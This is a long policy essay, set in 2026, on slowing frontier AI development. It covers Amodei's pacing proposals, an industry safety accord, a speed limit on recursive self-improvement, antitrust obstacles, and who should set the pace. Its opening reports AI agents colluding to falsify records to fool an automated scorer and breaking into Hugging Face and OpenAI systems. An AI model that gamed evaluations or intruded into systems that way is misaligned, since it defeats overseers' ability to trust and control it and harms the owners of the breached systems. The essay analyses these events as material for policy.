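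Amodei sees the agents as a fanatically devoted collective. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same aims could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Some evidence suggests that the agents were trying to cheat on a test rather than plotting against humanity. When they planned to falsify their records, their written reasoning was always about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* also quotes the investigators' finding that the agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". But the agents' limited aim did not protect Hugging Face, and better judgement would make a swarm like this more effective unless training also removed its willingness to cheat.

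Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's agents had been using such message boards in training since May, and that their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded both from the investigation.

Altman said OpenAI had paused its own training because of a security breach, the first he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He told a podcast that the company might have to pace development to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

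### Amodei's three steps, and the replies

In September Amodei told CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) that the technology's rate of growth was a warning sign. His essay that month proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with access like an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products.
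2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China, while recognising how hard it would be to verify.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once.

Amodei saw little point in the pause that the 2023 letter demanded. Models were then too weak to deceive or plan, and he compared studying them for safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good reason to value time more now than in 2023, but it applies only to laboratory research. Governments could have used the three years since to build the inspection system they now lack.

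Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported the plan within hours, but Jensen Huang dissented, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Trump called the fears behind it a hoax. In Beijing, experts in the Global Times objected that Amodei was also trying to hold China back.

### Why companies do not slow down alone

Four of the most powerful people in AI had agreed that the industry should slow down, but none of their companies could safely do so alone. If one company delayed its next model by six weeks while its rivals kept to METR's trend, the time horizons of the rivals' models would grow by about 30%. The company that delayed would lose customers and staff to its rivals, and the world would be little safer. As in the race model, each company's caution depends on how close its rivals are.

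Investors add to the pressure. In late September, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic had warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but still sold its shares in November.

American competition law makes it hard for AI companies to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to release new models only once a year, their customers would get fewer products, as they would from a cartel.

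Good intentions are not a reliable defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids led to unsafe structures, and the court replied that a group of competitors may not decide for itself that competition is harmful. An agreement to share safety tests would be easier to defend than an agreement to limit releases, but it would slow development less.

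*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that a developer whose model failed a danger test should stop some of its work and notify the others, who would stop related work too. The paper described several versions, from a voluntary one that relied on public pressure to one required by law. A legal requirement avoids the cartel problem, because companies that obey the same law have not agreed with each other to stop.

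Washington could also act more quickly through the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those that join a defence against antitrust lawsuits. Medical suppliers coordinated under such an agreement during the COVID-19 pandemic. Amodei writes in his essay that some forms of coordination would need the government's support.

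### An accord, a hotline and a leaked bill

On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
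2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

None of these layers includes a government inspector or limits how fast a company may train. At Meta, the committee would belong to a board that Zuckerberg controls. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

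The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

The US government also took a first step with China when it announced plans, around a Chinese state visit in September, for a hotline on which the two countries could report AI incidents. Amodei (2026) applauds the move in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, a quick call might persuade the Chinese government that it was an accident. But a hotline does not slow AI development, just as the one the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 did not stop them from building more missiles.

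In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. It would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

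The critics' objection to the court was reasonable, because a judge would have had to find the danger imminent, and the case for pacing is that companies should act before then.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's November essay took a tougher line than the leaked bill. It proposes five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
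- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing.** A company could not train or deploy a model above certain levels of ability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

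The essay also says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both.

The speed limit is the newest of these ideas. Amodei wants to prevent models from building their successors with no human involvement or understanding. He notes that companies have long used AI for routine parts of research, such as writing code to filter data, and he does not want to stop that. Casar's narrower bill would ban recursive self-improvement, whereas Amodei would allow much of it after a delay, which the law would initially set at perhaps 60 to 90 days and an agency could lengthen.

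A simple calculation shows what the wait would do. Suppose the next model needs 120 days of research with the help of the current one, and a newly trained model would double the pace. Without a wait, the research takes 60 days. With a 14-day wait, the old model does 14 days of the work, and the new one does the remaining 106 days' worth in 53, for a total of 67 days. In general, if a new model makes research *v* times as fast, a wait of *w* days adds

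*w*(1 − 1/*v*) days,

as long as the old model could not finish the work during the wait.

| How much the new model speeds up research | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 60 days | 67 days | 105 days |
| 10 times | 12 days | 25 days | 93 days |

A 90-day wait would slow research most when it is speeding up fastest, which is when the danger is greatest. It would barely affect research that is speeding up gently, but work that would otherwise take 12 days would take three months.

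Companies could get around the rule. It would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might train a series of slightly better ones. The ban also covers only capabilities research, but a tool that speeds up experiments helps both safety and capabilities researchers. Embedded evaluators could see which projects were using a new model, but they would have to judge what each project was for.

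Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future ones more capable. It also delayed the main training of its next model from November to at least January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work. The company says no incident prompted the delay.

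| Measure | Who has accepted it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Nobody outside the company |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Nobody |
| Incident hotline | The United States and China | Nobody; it limits no one's research |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Nobody outside the company |
| Five principles, with a 60-to-90-day wait | Nobody yet | A government agency, if Congress passed them |

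A company's public promises have some legal weight because regulators can punish it for deceiving customers or shareholders. Anthropic would risk punishment if it secretly broke its 14-day rule, but it could publicly end the rule at any time.

### "You need to stop the car"

Olle Häggström, who found Bostrom's case for a short pause abhorrent, is also unhappy with pacing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after the November essay. He calculates that if people lose control after six more generations of models, a 14-day wait for each generation would give humanity 84 extra days.

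Even that is generous, because he assumes that no progress happens during the waits. If research continued at half speed, the waits would add 42 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add six to nine months on the same assumptions. Amodei says safety research needs an extra year or two, so by his own standard the proposed law is a little too weak and Anthropic's version is far too weak. The fifth principle could make up the difference, since it would stop a company completely if its safety work fell behind, but its effect would depend on who set the thresholds.

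Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do. Supporters call this SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it against the blogger Scott Alexander. Häggström argues on moral grounds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, without conditions.

Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei gives no argument that powerful AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic's effort to lead on safety also encourages everyone to race.

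If Anthropic stopped, the direct effect would be small. American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so OpenAI or Google would soon reach the same point. The case for SURA therefore rests on the chance that stopping might persuade governments to act, since a company that gave up a fortune because it feared its own product would be hard to dismiss as self-interested. Anthropic could do this only once, however, and would then have no models of its own on which to test safety methods.

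### Should companies set their own speed?

AI companies know their own models, which is a reason to let them set the pace, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks trusting them would be a mistake. He believes Amodei's concern is sincere but notes that Amodei's proposals all suit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the law to require of others.

Karpf's best argument is about embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks admit supervisors because the government makes them, under threat of heavy fines. An evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill has no such backing. Karpf adds that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay would soon apply for one. He expects a relationship like that between the energy company Enron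 and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved its false accounts.

The Hugging Face investigation partly supports him. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, although they used about $400,000 of its computing services. They published embarrassing findings that no outsider could have made from public information. But OpenAI decided what they could examine and had the right to remove confidential details. The public can therefore learn a good deal from voluntary access if a company chooses to be open, but the company can still refuse access when it has most to hide. On the day of the White House ceremony, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins.

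Amodei's proposed law would address part of this objection by making evaluators compulsory at every frontier company. Bank supervision offers one model for paying them. The federal agency that supervises national banks charges them fees and hires its own examiners, so no bank can choose a friendlier examiner.

Karpf's charge that pacing protects the leaders is harder to answer. Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everyone slows down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. The law would cover only companies near the frontier, so smaller ones could catch up, but they would then face the same limits. The charge is less fair to the steps Anthropic has taken alone, because a six-week delay gives its rivals time to gain on it.

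### Governments and citizens' assemblies

A government can compel every company at once and does not depend on them for money. But the current US government wants to win the AI race and has told the industry to police itself. A power to set the speed would also be easy to abuse. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, a company might reasonably fear that officials critical of it would lengthen its wait and shorten a competitor's. Congress could reduce that risk by writing the minimum wait into law and requiring the agency to publish its reasons for any change.

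The choice of pace is partly a value judgment. A faster pace might bring cures sooner and a catastrophe closer, and experts have no special authority over how to weigh the two. The political theorist Hélène Landemore offers a way to put such questions to the public. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she argues that elections give power to an unrepresentative elite, and that ordinary citizens chosen by lottery should do more of the lawmaking. In a citizens' assembly, members hear from and question experts, discuss the matter in small groups and then make recommendations. Landemore also argues that a varied group can reason better than a group of similar experts, because its members notice different things.

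Ireland asked an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair to consider its ban on abortion, an issue politicians had avoided for decades. The members recommended ending the ban, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, however, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them.

An assembly on pacing would have some advantages over a company or a president. Few of its members would own much stock in AI companies, and they would include both 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds, whose interests in a delay differ greatly. The members could learn enough to decide what level of risk would justify stopping, though probably not how to test a model for that risk.

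Time is a bigger problem. Ireland took about a year and a half to get from the assembly's first meeting to the referendum. At the rate METR reports, models' time horizons would grow 32-fold in that period. So an assembly could not set the speed month by month, but it could decide the conditions for slowing and stopping and leave an agency to apply them.

An American assembly would also exclude people in other countries, who would share the risk. In 2021 organisers chose 100 people from around the world by lottery for a global assembly on climate change, but no government had to follow their recommendations.

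## Where the positions conflict and where they can be combined

Suppose an American company has just trained a model that can break into most corporate networks. A rival state will have an equally capable model in about six months, and an open-weight equivalent will probably appear in nine. The company has tested its model but still doesn't know whether it shares the company's aims or only behaves well when watched.

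### One model, four answers

Supporters of personal access would release the model after giving the government a short time to secure critical systems. Supporters of a national race would immediately give it to the security agencies and use it to build its successor. Supporters of a lockdown would let software makers, banks and power companies use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Supporters of a pause would keep it switched off and train nothing stronger until the company understood it.

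| Position | Who gets the model | Who may stop it | Danger left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal access | Everyone, as a service or a download | The company, or nobody once it publishes the weights | Misuse, up to nine months early; loss of control |
| National race | The government, the company and close allies | The government | Loss of control; concentration of power |
| Security lockdown | Vetted defenders | The company or a regulator | Loss of control; the rival from month six |
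| Development pause | Nobody | The government or a treaty body | The rival from month six and criminals from month nine, unless others stop too |

Only the pause addresses the risk from the model's unknown aims, but it leaves defenders least prepared for the open model. If they never use the current model and the open one arrives anyway, attackers will find every flaw still unfixed. A milder pause would let defenders use the current model under close supervision while nobody trained the next one. This combines a lockdown on one model with a pause on its successor, and it suits these facts better than any of the four positions alone.

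### Changing one fact at a time

If the open-weight equivalent were two weeks away instead of nine months, a vetted list would give its members a two-week head start and delay every other defender by two weeks. General release would then be the better choice.

If the model could design viruses instead of breaking into networks, general release would be the worst choice, and nine months would be too short to prepare defences. The urgent task would be to prevent the open equivalent, which would require the rival's help. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons might be possible because it is also in China's interest.

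The size of the lead over the rival matters most to supporters of a race. If the company led by six months and could establish the model's aims in four, they could accept the wait, because the company would still be two months ahead. If it needed a year, they would reject the wait with a six-month lead but could easily accept it with a three-year lead. So they disagree with supporters of a pause about what to do with this model only when checking it takes longer than the lead lasts.

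If the tests show that the model is secretly working against its makers, supporters of all four positions should want it shelved, because a country gains nothing from a weapon it cannot command and a personal agent that deceives its owner gives that person no power. If the tests instead show that it reliably obeys whoever runs it, the main reason for a pause would disappear, but the case for having several holders would become stronger, because a small group could do more with it.

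Two other changes could affect which policy people favor without changing any of the numbers. If the rival were Canada, few Americans would see a reason to race. If the American government had begun to ignore court rulings, a lockdown under its command could be more dangerous than the hackers it was meant to stop.

### The six conflicts

Personal access and a national race conflict over whether to publish a model's weights. If the company published them, the rival could make up six months with one download. If it sold the model as a service instead, the public could still use it, and the rival could only try to distil it. Huang expects a country to lead by having the world build on its open models. He may be right about market share, but a rival's army can download those models too.

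Supporters of personal access and supporters of security lockdown disagree about who may refuse a user, but only for the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos partly satisfies both sides, but it would not work for a model that users can download, because they can remove the filters.

Supporters of access object to a pause because the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute would keep it, and no newcomer could train a better model than theirs. Everyone could still have access to existing models during a pause, but inspectors could not recall a published model if it turned out to be capable of research the pause forbids.

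Supporters of a national race and of a security lockdown both want the same AI facilities guarded. But supporters of a race treat the rival country as an opponent, while those who want a lockdown to prevent proliferation need its cooperation, because terrorists can use model weights from either country. A government that cuts off a rival's chips may later struggle to get it to sign an agreement about weights.

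Supporters of a race and supporters of a pause disagree about whether to train the next model while the rival is still training. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's June report on why a pause tempts participants to cheat, which is that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". Chip controls can help both sides at first, since they slow the rival and leave fewer chips for inspectors to count during a pause. Later, the rival may demand an end to the controls as a condition of signing a pause agreement.

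A security lockdown makes a pause harder for other countries to verify. An isolated site that keeps out spies also keeps out foreign inspectors, who can't tell from outside whether a guarded laboratory is obeying the pause. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". This would satisfy a supporter of lockdown whose main fear is a stolen model, but not a supporter of a national race, because a rival could use the published training methods to catch up.

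### Amodei: stay ahead, restrict and slow down

Most people who shape this debate hold a mixture of the four positions. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei admitted that building AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead. He called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian states would carry on even if every company in the democracies slowed down. He proposed denying those states chips for a few years so that democracies could use their lead to build AI more carefully.

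By September Amodei was asking the whole industry to pace itself. His two essays are consistent as long as the slowdown takes less time than the American lead provides. But he wants an extra year or two for safety research, and the lead is several months. He expects better controls to widen it over three to five years, while in June he thought that another year or two of current trends would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". On that timeline, he would need much of the extra lead before the controls had produced it. His plan therefore depends heavily on its last and hardest step, an understanding with China.

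Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* found a different inconsistency in the January essay. Amodei expected civilisation-threatening AI within a year or two, yet he wanted to begin with laws that only made companies disclose more. California took almost three years after ChatGPT appeared to pass such a law, so any binding rules that followed would probably have come too late. He answered much of this criticism in June, when he called for a regulator that could block a model's release.

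### Altman: open models and a brake

Altman supports open models and also wants governments to be able to slow frontier AI development. These positions are compatible if limits on training take effect before a model is published, since they don't affect copies that people have already downloaded. In the hypothetical case, the limits would have to stop whoever was building the open equivalent, possibly in China, within nine months.

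OpenAI's research plan is harder to reconcile with slowing AI development. The first of its three goals is to build an automated AI researcher, and Altman and Pachocki think AI may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* says the call for slowing sits "somewhat awkwardly" beside such goals. Altman and Pachocki reply that people will need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment. They may be right, but the same system could instead be used to make the next model stronger. The plan is consistent with a slowdown only if someone outside OpenAI can limit what the automated researcher works on.

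### Hendrycks, Buterin and the plan for 2040

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the United States to compete, keep dangerous models from terrorists and deter any bid for sole control of advanced AI. These aims are compatible because the proposal calls for only moderate security, so rivals could detect a bid for dominance in time to sabotage it. However, spies who can watch a project may also be able to steal from it, so the United States could not count on a long lead. Under the proposal, the country would compete by staying strong in chips and industry, which would not satisfy anyone who wants a Manhattan Project for AI.

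Buterin would spread defensive technology first and keep a temporary worldwide cut in computing power as a last resort. The order makes sense, but someone would have to control the cut, and they would have more central power than he accepts anywhere else. The cut would fit his principles only if it slowed everyone equally, with no exemption for a favoured army or company. It also would not help in the hypothetical case, because most existing chips lack the controls needed to impose it.

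Kokotajlo and five co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposed another combination in July 2026. They would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified deal between the major powers, while several companies in several countries advanced slowly and in the open. The plan addresses both loss of control and concentration of power. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, more developers usually meant more danger, but that model did not include inspectors. The plan's weak point is that a developer could break away and start with everyone else's published methods, so openness would make cheating more rewarding as well as easier to notice.

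### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the most important division is over whether to race to superintelligence. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) describes Camp A as those who want to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because they think someone else will otherwise get there first, and Camp B as those who do not want to race. Members of both camps, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. But none of the heads of the American frontier companies signed the institute's 2025 statement when Tegmark offered it to them.

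He added that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B favours binding standards like those for medicines. That link has since weakened. Amodei, for example, now wants a regulator modelled on the one for aircraft but still wants to stay ahead.

An OpenAI employee replied that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is, and that a ban would probably drive its development into secrecy, which would be terrible for safety. Secrecy is a danger if inspectors cannot find hidden projects, but companies already develop models in private without a ban. Another commenter noted that biologists held back from some genetic research in the 1970s without a law requiring it. But genetic engineering was not yet an industry, whereas Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market is now tied to AI.

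Other readers objected to dividing the debate into two camps. One wanted to seek global coordination while preparing for the race to continue, and did not want a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a longer reply, similarly argues that two plans are compatible. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement and build superintelligence safely later, and Plan 2 is to make the best of a race that nobody stops. The reply adds that Plan 2 seems to get far more money, so even someone with more hope for Plan 2 might conclude that extra funding would do more good for Plan 1.

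A commenter answered that people who are not trying to stop the race have a reason to speed up, so that the careful developer stays ahead. This objection is fair when applied to a company that trains frontier models, but much weaker when applied to a government or a university, which can fund safety research or negotiate a treaty without building such models.

A small poll also suggests that opinion divides into more than two camps. Under a copy of *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader reported 39 votes on what to do about advanced AI. Thirteen percent never wanted it built, 26% wanted some form of pause now, and 21% would pause only after a particular event or threshold. Another 31% preferred other regulation, and 5% wanted to accelerate development in a safe American laboratory. About half therefore favored a conditional pause or other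 regulation, though the voters were self-selected.

### Disagreements of fact and of trust

Evidence could settle some of these disputes. Commenters on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* disagreed about whether people can keep a model correctable as it gets stronger, whether its abilities will increase suddenly, and whether a pause becomes less stable the longer it lasts. Researchers can study the first question now, but the other two may stay open until it is too late for the answers to help.

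Nate Soares thinks the uncertainty is a reason to stop. In remarks that Mowshowitz reprints, he says experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that engineers facing such a disagreement over a bridge would close it immediately. This is a good reply to anyone who finds 5% acceptable, but the comparison leaves out the possibility that a rival might gain power by building advanced AI first. A person who fears Chinese domination almost as much as extinction could agree with Soares about the danger and still want to go ahead.

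The argument about China is partly about facts and partly about trust. Goldstein supports Anthropic's June warning, but points out that the word "China" never appears in its analysis. He believes Beijing is interested in safeguards largely as a way to blunt the American advantage. Dean W. Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July statement on pacing, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Whether Beijing would attempt a hidden training run is mostly a matter of trust. How reliably inspectors could catch one is a factual question, and the better they are at it, the less trust matters.

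In his January essay, Amodei ranks the groups he fears might use AI to seize or keep power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are strong in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Zuckerberg would rank companies with closed models much higher. Yudkowsky and Soares would say the list leaves out the greatest danger, the AI itself. Two people who rank these dangers differently could agree on every number in the invented case and still give the model to different holders.

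Some people also distrust those making the proposals. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Some commenters on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* thought that most people who work on a safer race are after status or influence, while others had talked to such people and found them sincere. Proof of their motives, good or bad, would not show how hard alignment is.

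Outside enforcement can make AI developers' motives matter less. If a regulator can block Anthropic's models as readily as anyone else's, the public does not have to decide whether Amodei is sincere. But someone has to appoint the regulator, and a person who trusts neither the US nor the Chinese government will not feel much safer with inspectors the two governments chose together.
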